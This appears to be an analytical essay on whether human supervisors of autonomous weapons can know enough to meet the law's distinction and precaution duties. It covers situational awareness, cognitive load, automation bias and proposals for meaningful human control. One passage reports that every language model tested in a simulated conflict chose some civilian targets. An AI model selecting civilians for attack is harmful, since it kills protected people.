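# Situational awareness and cognitive load in the human supervision of autonomous weapons

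## What attackers must know about their targets, and what situational awareness means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Armed forces can still assign a supervisor, a person who approves the weapon's attacks, monitors them or can stop them. Supervisors usually work through a screen, often from far away. International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians (the principle of distinction) and to take precautions that reduce the danger to civilians. Nobody can carry out these duties without knowing something about the people and objects under attack. It is an open question whether supervisors can know enough, given the limits of human attention and the little time that an automated attack may leave.

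Suppose a supervisor is watching video from six armed drones over farmland a few kilometres behind a front line. Nothing has happened for most of an hour. Then one drone's software draws a red box round a white pickup truck on a dirt road and labels it hostile. Two men sit in the back beside something long under a tarpaulin. A ten-second countdown starts, and when it ends the drone will fire unless the supervisor presses a button to stop it. The other five drones keep sending video. The supervisor sees roughly what the camera shows, but very little of what led the software to its label. What would this person have to know before letting the countdown finish, and could anyone learn it in ten seconds?

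### The legal rules

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies to international armed conflicts. Its basic rule, Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish" between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

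Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related categories, such as certain militias. In case of doubt, it requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian. An attacker who sees two men without uniforms in the back of a pickup must therefore presume they are civilians unless there is reason to think otherwise.

Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack. They lose that protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so the supervisor may need to know what the two men are doing as well as who they are. The article also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is also indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive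 in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects such as the truck. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank passes the first part by its nature, but a pickup can pass only through its current or intended use, and it may carry rockets in the morning and food in the afternoon. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not serving the enemy's military action. The article gives a place of worship, a house and a school as examples of such objects. It does not mention vehicles, but a white pickup plausibly belongs in the same class.

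Article 57 turns these prohibitions into things that people have to do. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they should expect excessive civilian harm.

A separate paragraph requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters specified who must verify targets but not who must cancel attacks, and lawyers disagree about how much of either duty falls on a supervisor in the last seconds before a strike.

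These articles do not require certainty. They set the standard of knowledge with phrases such as "everything feasible", "in case of doubt" and "may be expected", and the treaty does not define the first of these. Some states have said how they interpret it; Algeria declared when it joined that feasible precautions are those feasible in view of the circumstances and the information and means available at the time (the declaration is reproduced in WIPO's collection of national laws). On that reading, the supervisor is responsible for what they could have found out in ten seconds with the screen in front of them, not for what an investigator learns a week later. But other people designed the screen and set the counter to ten seconds, so the attacking side partly decided how much information would be "available" long before the truck appeared.

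Several major military powers have not joined Protocol I. According to a United Nations list dated 14 June 2024, India, Pakistan, Iran, Türkiye, the United States and Israel are not parties, though the United States and Israel have joined a later protocol, of 2005, on a protective emblem. Russia, China, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom are all parties to Protocol I.

States outside the treaty are still bound by customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states generally do and accept as binding. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as custom, both in wars between states and in civil wars. In the ICRC's study of that custom, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Precautions in Attack*, find that state practice has established the duties to take constant care to spare civilians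 and to take all feasible precautions. If they are right, distinction and precaution bind the United States and Israel as much as the United Kingdom. Such a study is only evidence of custom, though, and governments can contest it. The presumption of civilian status in doubtful cases is less firmly established than the other rules. The US Department of Defense denied in its 2015 *Law of War Manual* that custom contains such a presumption, then moved much closer to one in a July 2023 revision.

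### Due care

The American philosopher Michael Walzer offered an ethical counterpart to these precautions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He started from the doctrine of double effect, which allows a soldier to do something that will probably kill civilians if the soldier is aiming at a legitimate target, the deaths are neither the goal nor a means to it, and the good achieved outweighs the harm. Walzer thought this far too easy to satisfy, since almost any bomber crew can truthfully say it did not want the civilians dead. He therefore required a second intention, that soldiers also set out to reduce the harm they foresee and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

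Walzer's best-known illustration comes from a soldier's memoir of the First World War. British troops were clearing cellars in a French village by throwing grenades into them. Because civilians might be sheltering below, the men shouted down first, which gave any German soldier in the cellar a chance to shoot. Walzer held that the troops were obliged to accept that risk for the villagers' sake. He thought the obligation ended roughly where more risk would doom the operation or cause too many losses for it to be repeated, and that it varied with the urgency of the situation and the available technology.

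Walzer's requirement, applied to the pickup, means that the supervisor cannot let the counter run merely because no sign of a civilian is visible. Somebody has to look for signs. A supervisor at a distant console runs no bodily risk, but looking carries other risks. The truck may get away, or the drone may have to fly lower, where gunners can hit it. If the thing under the tarpaulin really is a rocket, the delay may endanger friendly troops down the road. The comparison with the cellars is imperfect, since the men who shouted were mostly risking their own lives. Still, Walzer offers a view on how much an attacker should be willing to lose to find out who is there, which the word "feasible" leaves open.

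### Situational awareness

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines. In 1995 she defined it as perceiving what is in the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. These are three levels, each building on the one before. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, applies this account to the control of weapons.

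At **level 1, perception**, the supervisor notices the truck, its direction, the two men and the long shape under the tarpaulin. The supervisor should also notice what lies outside the red box, such as a child on a bicycle two hundred metres up the road. Dust, a coarse image or looking at another drone's video can cause the supervisor to miss these things.

At **Level 2, comprehension**, the supervisor works out whether the long shape is a rocket tube or an irrigation pipe, and whether the men are fighters or farm workers. Distinction depends mostly on this level, because the same image is consistent with either answer. A supervisor can see every detail correctly and still misjudge what the men and the object are.

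At **level 3, projection**, the supervisor foresees where the truck will be when the missile arrives. By then it may have pulled into a farmyard or drawn level with the bicycle. The law's phrase "may be expected" requires this kind of forecast, so nobody can apply the rule of proportionality with perception and comprehension alone.

The supervisor needs to be aware of the weapon as well as the road. Puscas points out that good situational awareness helps an operator realise that the automation is performing incorrectly, or that a situation is outside what it can handle. Drawing on the technical literature, she says that people should be able to observe a controllable system's status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does. The stop button in the scene lets the supervisor influence the weapon, but it does not help them predict its behaviour if nobody has told them that the software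 learned from pictures of army lorries in open desert.

A team can also have situational awareness. On Endsley's account, each member needs the awareness their own responsibilities require, and members share awareness where their goals overlap. An intelligence officer may know the village well while the supervisor knows only what the video shows. That arrangement works if the officer's knowledge reaches the supervisor before the countdown ends.

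Soldiers sometimes use the term more broadly. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) quotes a 2001 US Army publication in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The publication defines situational awareness as an "understanding of the operational environment in all of its dimensions", including politics, culture, the economy and demography as well as military factors. By this definition, the supervisor of the pickup ought to know that it is planting season and farmers are moving pipe. It would also help to know that men in the district carry rifles to weddings, or that the two sides agreed a local truce that morning.

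The two definitions are compatible, since this kind of background lets a person go from perceiving the shape to comprehending it. But they set very different standards for calling a supervisor "aware". Researchers can test awareness in Endsley's sense, for example by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what is on the road and where it is heading. Nobody has a comparable test for understanding a district's politics, and no display can deliver that understanding in ten seconds, so a supervisor who lacks it at the start of a shift will have to work without it. A system could therefore do well on the narrow measure in a laboratory and still leave its supervisors ignorant of the one local fact that would have saved the two men.

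### Cognitive load

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds the small amount of information they are using at the moment. With six drones, the supervisor has to keep track of which one is short of fuel, which is close to friendly troops, and whether the red box on the screen is new or the one from a minute ago. Each time the supervisor switches drones, they have to rebuild their mental picture of a different place.

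Too much load makes monitoring worse because information arrives faster than operators can take it in. Some of it goes unread, and they may accept the machine's label instead of checking it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. Puscas lists data overload among the difficulties operators face even when their job is "merely" oversight.

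Too little load also does harm, because people are poor at watching for rare events. Puscas calls it unreasonable to expect sustained vigilance from someone in a supervisory role, because a passive task makes people disengage. One expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for long stretches and then something suddenly does, and the operator has to get back into the thinking behind the task just when it matters. Researchers call the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor an automated task the out-of-the-loop problem. Better automation can make it worse, because supervisors have almost no reason to stay alert when a system almost never fails. Much of this research comes from automation outside weapons, including road vehicles and air traffic control, so applying it to armed drones is partly an inference, though a reasonable one. The experiments on supervising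 several vehicles test that inference more directly.

Designers cannot solve the problem of load just by aiming for a moderate level, because the supervisor in the scene goes from too little to too much within a minute. An hour of empty road has dulled their attention, and then a truck, a label, a counter and five other videos compete for it. Having had little to do for an hour does not give the supervisor extra attention for the busy ten seconds.

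### Who decides to attack

How much a lapse of attention matters depends on what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Militaries and their critics commonly distinguish three arrangements.

In the first, often called having a human "in the loop", a person approves each attack. The drone may find and mark the truck, but it cannot fire until the supervisor consents, so it does not fire if the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

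In the second arrangement, the human is "on the loop", which means the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes the strike, as in the scene with the pickup. If the weapon needed approval, a supervisor looking in the wrong direction would only miss an opportunity to attack, but here the weapon fires anyway and may kill two farm workers.

In the third, no person intervenes after activation, either because the designers provided no way to do so or because the enemy has jammed the radio link. This is usually called "out of the loop", which is easily confused with the out-of-the-loop problem described above, where supervisors have full power to step in but have lost track of what is going on. Even when nobody can step in, people have shaped the attack beforehand. Besides control through interaction during use, Puscas describes controls on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack,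 and controls on where commanders use it.

A weapon is autonomous if it can go from search to attack without human help, even if a person can veto the attack. A weapon that must wait for approval of each target does not meet this definition. Puscas likewise writes that a system is not autonomous as such if it detects a target with machine learning and presents it to an operator who decides whether to engage, though some of its functions are autonomous.

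Suchman's definition is harder to apply to a veto. It covers weapons that identify and select human targets and begin the use of force under machine control, where delegating to the machine precludes "deliberative and accountable human intervention". Whether the drone over the pickup qualifies would depend on whether anyone can deliberate in ten seconds. She excludes defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an uninhabited device, because she is concerned with people as targets. Her test is close to what diplomats call meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon to make real decisions about its attacks.

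Decision-support systems are software that suggests or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to attack. They need not be connected to a weapon. An analyst might receive a list of forty suspicious trucks, choose one and pass it to a pilot. In law and on paper, a person makes a decision before any strike, but in practice how well they can assess the target depends heavily on the pace. Suchman warns that increasing automation leaves less time to assess a situation, and this applies to people who approve targets as well as to those who can veto them. At forty trucks an hour, the analyst has ninety seconds for each. If the analyst spends only two of those seconds reading the label and pressing "approve", the two men in the pickup are hardly safer than they were with the counter.

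## The case that supervision cannot supply the awareness distinction needs

In her 2016 briefing paper, Suchman argues that a machine cannot have the situational awareness that distinction requires. She also argues that automation takes away the time people need to use their own. Only the second claim concerns supervisors, and it could be true even if machines were good at recognising civilians.

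### Rules that leave room for judgment

Suchman's claim about machines starts from how soldiers follow orders. Whoever writes an order cannot know the exact conditions in which soldiers will carry it out, so they have to recognise whether a situation is the sort the order was meant for. An instruction to protect a convoy, for example, does not list every gesture that counts as a threat. Suchman considers this vagueness necessary rather than a drafting flaw, because it makes an order usable in situations its author did not foresee. International humanitarian law also depends on this ability to recognise situations, since the principle of distinction presupposes people who can read a scene well enough to apply it.

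A machine's ability to tell civilians from combatants has to come from its designers. On Suchman's account, they must specify unambiguously when it should act, including in matters the law left to judgment. She finds no definition of a civilian that they could use. Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and on her reading the Geneva Convention of 1949 falls back on "common sense". Cameras and heat sensors may establish that a shape is human, but not whether the person is a civilian or a combatant. Uniforms would help if fighters reliably wore them. Software that recognises faces or ways of walking needs either a database of known people or a profile of suspicious ones, and profiles misidentify people. Her example is the "signature strike", in which analysts looked for people whose behaviour matched a pattern they thought typical of terrorists.

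She doesn't think testing would settle the matter either. She borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. A simulation can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the situation in which the software will be used. Engineers learn whether it does from repeated trials in realistic conditions, which Suchman thinks are impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. In war, the enemy is also trying to defeat the designers' assumptions. She concludes that lethal autonomous weapons violate humanitarian law and that states should prohibit them. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, objects that critics who argue from the machines' inability to distinguish have misunderstood the principle.

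The step about specification has weakened the most over time, because designers of image-recognition software no longer write definitions. They train the software on thousands of labelled pictures, and it learns to find dogs without anyone defining a dog. Suchman answers in a footnote that learning software still depends on data in set formats and cannot take in whatever a scene contains.

Somebody has to label the images, and in the hardest cases an image does not contain the information needed to label it. A civilian's protection depends on whether they are directly participating in hostilities, which *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes as a person's specific involvement in hostile acts, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. Two photographs of a man beside a truck can look identical even though he is waiting to load rockets in one and waiting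 for a lift in the other, so a label on either photograph records only what the labeller believed.

### What machines can recognise now

Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was "no empirical evidence of progress" towards the situational awareness that distinction needs. Software can now extract far more information from an image, so her statement needs checking against recent work.

Some of that work concerns perception, the first of Endsley's levels. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small detector for varied settings, including thermal and night-vision imagery. Such software can still fail in the field. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) evaluated person detection on a cheap single-board computer, using colour images taken from as high as 117 metres. The detector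 almost never picked out a person in earth-coloured clothes who kept still (coverage ranged from 0 to 7.5%), and good benchmark scores did not carry over to the field. The same paper describes an earlier search drone that found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, so the weakness is specific to this kind of detection.

Suchman granted in 2016 that sensors might be able to find a person, but she asked for more than that. For distinction, software would have to learn categories of people, and much of the research does not supply them. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, sorts public datasets into those that label only humans and those that include "human" among other classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested detectors for military use with just two classes, person and vehicle. The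 researchers merged cars and buses with tanks and military trucks to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. However accurate such a detector became, it would give the white pickup and a tank the same label. Shuvo and colleagues include a "Soldier" class, which might help with troops in uniform but not with two men in work clothes.

Some protected people and places are easier to recognise than others. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) argued that recognising protective symbols and basic signs of surrender ranged from easy to difficult but was not impossible. It showed software finding the markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks, which are designed to be recognised. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most of the people whom the law protects wear no such markings. A weapon would have to identify them by their condition,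 for example by telling a wounded soldier on the ground from one lying in ambush.

Reports from Ukraine also suggest caution. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine vision could lock onto a target from a stored image but could not independently distinguish targets. In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a developer whose company makes remotely controlled machine guns warned that software may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because both may wear the same uniform. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If the claim is true, it shows that someone was willing to try this, but not how well the drones told people apart.

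The best evidence against Suchman comes from general-purpose AI models that take in pictures and respond in words. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), such models directed a team of drones defending a perimeter. In the published examples, a stronger model identified civilian camera drones and advised against using defenders on them, while a cheaper model treated the same aircraft as threats. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three small models on a similar task, and each confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Newer and larger models may well do better.

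Both papers, though, deal with what objects look like. Soldiers in Ukraine have used ordinary camera drones to spot for artillery, so a correct description of a drone does not show whether it is taking part in the fighting. Recognising a civilian object also does not guarantee sparing it. Every language model tested in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) chose some civilian targets in a simulated conflict.

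Suchman's statement therefore needs narrowing. Machines have become better at detecting people, and some can make a fair guess at what an object is for. There seems to be no public test in which software classified real people as civilians or combatants and someone later established which they were, though an army might well keep such a test secret. The recent work neither confirms nor refutes Suchman's further claim that the problem is unsolvable.

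### The time left for people

Suppose the software over the farmland does learn to tell fighters from farm workers, and is right nineteen times in twenty. A supervisor who is there to catch the twentieth case still has only ten seconds to do it. Suchman's greater concern is that autonomous weapons might make meaningful human control impossible, as well as bypassing it. She accepts human-machine teams only where the designers have preserved the time people need to assess a situation.

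The claim about machines can also be true when the claim about supervisors is false. If the software is very bad at recognising civilians, a supervisor with twenty minutes, a second camera and a telephone line to someone who knows the village may still be able to identify them. The claim about machines is therefore not enough, on its own, to condemn a supervised weapon. Suchman's definition allows for this by exempting weapons that leave people able to deliberate, but she never says how long deliberation takes.

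She draws her evidence that time is shrinking from history. Armed forces have justified automation by the need to act faster, and the resulting complex networks create new weaknesses, which become a reason for more automation. She compares this with "launch on warning", the practice of firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's have landed. The judgment has also become harder for people, she says, because irregular wars have blurred the line between fighters and everyone else, and military networks carry more noise along with more information.

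The trend she describes is plausible, but she gives no measurements of how much time supervisors have or need. The trend also isn't inevitable, because the army could use the same software to flag the pickup ten minutes earlier and give the supervisor more time to look at it.

### Fast and slow judgment

Psychology helps explain why those seconds matter so much. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) builds on the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made familiar. Automatic reasoning is quick and works well for routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberation is slower and draws on attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and overriding it takes attention, which a supervisor with five other videos to watch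 may not have. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning group that also included Suchman and is unconnected with the ICRC.

Sharkey lists four habits of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous for choosing targets. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, so they treat a possible target as a definite one. They invent intentions to fit fragments of evidence, and might mistake men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. They tend to believe what they are told, including what a computer suggests. They also fail to consider what evidence is missing.

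Sharkey illustrates missing evidence with an imagined man firing a rifle. The man looks hostile, and the scene makes sense without more information. A quick look around might reveal that he is shooting a wolf that is hunting his goats.

A supervisor could get every visible detail of that scene right and still have the man killed, because the wolf that explains his rifle is outside the frame. Extra time is not enough by itself, since a supervisor who studied the same picture for an hour would still see a rifle and no wolf. The supervisor also needs to be able to turn the camera or ask someone who knows the place.

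Quick judgment can be sound. Sharkey gives tennis as an example of a task that automatic processes handle well, and an experienced operator might recognise a rocket tube as fast as a player reads a serve. But a tennis player finds out at once where the ball landed. A supervisor may never learn who was in the truck, and could repeat the same mistake for years while growing more confident.

### Five levels of control

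Governments often promise "human control" without saying how much they mean. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, pointed out that the phrase could cover pressing a button to start an attack, or even just programming a weapon for its mission. Sharkey distinguishes five levels of human control, adapted from research on how people supervise machines, and judges them largely by whether they allow deliberation.

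1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls this the ideal. The person is fully aware of the target area, is mentally engaged, has time to weigh the target's importance and the likely incidental harm, and can call the attack off quickly.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack. Sharkey could accept this if the person really deliberates, including about whether anything on the list is a lawful target at all. Ranked lists worry him, because a hurried operator will tend to take the top entry.
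3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. Sharkey rejects this because operators come to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it, as with the pickup. Sharkey rejects this too. The short time reinforces automation bias, and a weapon that fires by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. His example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003 (he gives the year as 2004).
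5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement. Sharkey rejects this because the weapon is then autonomous in selecting targets and in using force.

Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is the most surprising. At this level the familiar human "in the loop" approves a single suggested target, and Sharkey thinks that approval may be worth very little. But he treats levels 2 and 3 unevenly. He would accept a list of targets if the operator had enough time and attention, yet he rejects a single suggestion whatever the conditions. An analyst with half an hour to study one truck is surely better placed than one with a minute to choose from a list of forty. By Sharkey's own account of reasoning, time and spare attention should matter more than the number of suggestions. The Tomahawk experiment is evidence that operators follow bad advice. That is a good reason to distrust routine approval,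 but it doesn't show that nobody can approve a target carefully.

A later ICRAC paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), keeps the five levels with small changes but makes the required level depend on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. Sharkey (2016) had already allowed for a narrow exception, writing in *Staying in the loop* that for the foreseeable future nobody could guarantee that autonomous weapons would comply fully with the law, "except perhaps in some very narrowly subscribed circumstances". Shooting down missiles at sea is an obvious candidate. According to Sari (2026), armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against plainly military objects of that sort, in places with few civilians, but advances in AI are likely to widen the range of targets and settings.

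### "Full" and "adequate" awareness

Sharkey ends with five conditions he considers necessary for meaningful human control. The commander or operator should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. They should also be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in it, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop it quickly.

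Five years earlier, the British campaign group Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", had set a lower standard. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) calls for "adequate contextual information" about the target area. It also says that operators and planners should know why the software has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is meant to achieve, and what immediate and later effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

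Each standard rules out the scene with the pickup, for partly different reasons. ICRAC would object that the supervisor has neither full awareness nor time to think. Article 36 would object that the drone fires if nobody does anything, and that the supervisor doesn't know what led to the label.

The two groups disagree about whether it is enough for a person to approve targets that software proposes. An officer might spend fifteen minutes on one proposed truck, study the road in both directions and find out why the software chose it. That could satisfy Article 36, but Sharkey rejects the arrangement however much the officer knows.

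Taken literally, ICRAC's demand would also rule out a gun crew firing at map coordinates behind a hill, and a ship's automatic defence against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate. Article 36 discusses ship defences and "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which search an area for a vehicle and fire at it, without condemning either. It reports the argument that operators can use these weapons lawfully because they understand the sensors and control where, or for how long, the sensors work. It criticises British military doctrine for giving no guidance on setting those limits. Article 36 is stricter than ICRAC in one respect, since none of ICRAC's five conditions requires the operator to know why the machine picked the target.

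Three years later, Article 36 (2016) said more about what makes information adequate. The group accepts that attackers already live with some uncertainty about the effects of their weapons and the places where they use them. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under human control. Information also becomes outdated, so a weapon that runs for a long time may need someone able to stop it. The paper's example is a group of fighting vehicles. Attacking them one after another might be reasonable within a bounded area that the commander knows about, but as the area grows, the commander knows less about what is in it. The group admits that the law alone does not determine the point at which a legal assessment becomes unreasonable.

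No attacker has "full" awareness, although it looks like a firmer standard. An artillery officer does not know who has walked into a building since the last reconnaissance picture, and soldiers on foot don't know what is behind the next wall. Protocol I requires what is feasible. Taken literally, a demand for full awareness would rule out nearly every attack in modern war, so it could not explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons in particular. Sharkey is unclear on this point, because he uses the same phrase to describe level 1, which he calls the ideal, and then lists it first among his necessary conditions. Full awareness is reasonable enough as an ideal, but someone would then have to say how far short of it a lawful attacker may fall, which Article 36 left open.

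The critics' worry makes more sense as a worry about who chooses the target. The artillery officer may not know who is in the building, but has at least chosen that building. The ICRC (2026) points out in a position paper that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know beforehand which person or object it will hit, or exactly when and where. A supervisor with a veto is supposed to make up for this, since the red box shows which truck the weapon will hit. On this view, the supervisor needs to know as much about the truck as the officer should have known about the building before choosing it, though not everything about the farmland. The supervisor has ten seconds to find this out, while the officer may have had a day.

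## The case that design, training and limits on use can make supervision adequate

People who think supervision can work point to the choices that made the scene with the pickup so hard, such as the ten-second countdown and the six drones. They argue that how much a supervisor can know depends on the task. If supervisors can't do the job, they think the army should change the weapon or the mission until they can, and should not use the weapon if no change is enough.

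### What an operator needs before using a weapon

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, set out an early version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In their account, meaningful human control has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
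- operators have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

"Enough information" is close to Article 36's "adequate" and far less than the "full" awareness Sharkey asked for. Horowitz and Scharre tie the amount to the lawfulness of a particular action, so it varies with the target. An officer attacking a warship in open sea needs to know fairly little about it, while one attacking a pickup on a farm road needs to know who is in the back and what they are carrying.

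Requiring testing and training allows part of the work to be done when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose trials have shown that the software mistakes one farm pickup in five for a military vehicle. A supervisor who learned the error rate in training can take it into account within ten seconds, rather than having only the red box to go on.

The components come with no way to check whether they are present, so any army can declare that its operators are informed. An army could instead run its operators through simulated attacks and count how many civilians they let the weapon kill, but Horowitz and Scharre don't say what score would be good enough. A later section covers experiments on whether better screens and training improve such scores.

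### Matching control to the weapon, the target and the setting

If the information needed varies so much, the amount of supervision should perhaps vary too. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, reject any model that applies the same control to every weapon. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* sets out their proposal, which they developed beyond their earlier ICRAC paper.

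They begin with three roles that people must fill. A person must act as a fail-safe who can prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. Someone must also be in a position to answer for what happens. They hold, finally, that a human being must exercise moral agency in the decision, because leaving it to a machine offends the dignity of those it may kill. The amount of control can vary, but they reject any arrangement that leaves one of these roles unfilled.

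Existing weapons show why the amount of supervision should vary. Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome defend against incoming objects, and diplomats have not challenged their autonomy. Israel's Harpy NG meets the same broad definition of an autonomous weapon, but it can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. It has little ability to distinguish between objects, and civilians may come into view while it circles. After eight hours, the information the operator had at launch may be out of date. Article 36 raises this concern about weapons that operate for long periods.

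Under this approach, the pickup would call for close control because the drone is being used offensively, the truck is a military target only if someone is using it for military purposes, and farm workers are nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore probably agree with Sharkey that the countdown is unacceptable, but they could still allow a defence against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate. That answers one complaint about ICRAC's conditions, which seemed to rule out both.

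An army that decides for itself which of its weapons need less supervision has an obvious reason to be lenient. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels of control by default, because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave. States could make exceptions only by international agreement, for specific weapons and uses.

This puts the burden of proof on those who want less supervision. It would also take a lot of diplomacy. By 2015 at least thirty countries already had defences that could fire under supervision when an attack came too fast for people to respond, and each kind would need an exception. States might easily agree on those, since hardly anyone objects to them. A state that wanted an exception for weapons that hunt trucks would probably not get one, and might then stay outside the agreement.

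### Controls on the weapon, the setting and the interaction

Puscas describes three kinds of control: over the weapon, over the environment of use, and through human-machine interaction. They come from a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and she writes that they are now widely thought to set practical limits on autonomous weapons. Each changes the question a supervisor has to answer before the countdown ends.

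If the weapon's designers allow its software to attack only tanks, it should never draw a box round the pickup, and the supervisor no longer has to work out what is under the tarpaulin. But the drone will also ignore a pickup that does carry rockets, and an enemy who learns this will put more rockets on pickups.

A commander can control the environment by sending the drones only to a stretch of road that civilians have left, and only for an hour after someone has checked it. A truck that appears there is more likely to be hostile, which makes the supervisor's task easier. The supervisor still has to judge whether it is, because the truck could belong to a farmer who refused to leave.

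To change the interaction, the army could give each supervisor one drone instead of six, let them turn the camera, and make the weapon hold fire unless they consent. It could also connect supervisors to the intelligence officer who knows the village. These changes, especially the last two, make the weapon start to look like one that a person operates, and the army gives up some of the speed and savings in personnel it bought the drones for.

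For Puscas, the interface (the screens, buttons and software through which a person interacts with the weapon) lets an operator step in when the other controls fail or when events on the ground "invalidate planning assumptions". A child cycling into the empty stretch of road is such an event. Limits on the weapon and the area where it operates reduce how often the supervisor must intervene, but the remaining cases are those nobody planned for.

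She says operators need a usable interface, meaning one that lets them do what they are trying to do, and enough training to use it well. Machine learning makes both harder to provide. A more complex weapon tends to have a more complex interface, which takes longer to learn. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the operators' understanding of how it behaves can become outdated, and they may trust it too much or too little.

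One remedy is to show operators part of the software's reasoning, for example on a dashboard. Puscas thinks such efforts are important but warns that the added complexity can itself weaken human control. In the farmland case, a display showing that the software based its label on the tarpaulin would be valuable to a supervisor with five minutes, but a supervisor with ten seconds may spend four of them reading it and miss the bicycle.

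### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has made a version of this approach official policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its resemblance to Horowitz and Scharre's components reflects their work on it. Scharre led the group that drafted the original, and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision.

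The directive covers design, testing and use, and extends to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, as shown in the text CNAS (2023) published with Scharre's comments. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions. Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the state of the system, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more instructions.

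Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces receive them. Exemptions include supervised weapons that target objects to defend bases or vessels against sudden attacks. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, so a proposal for one would go to review.

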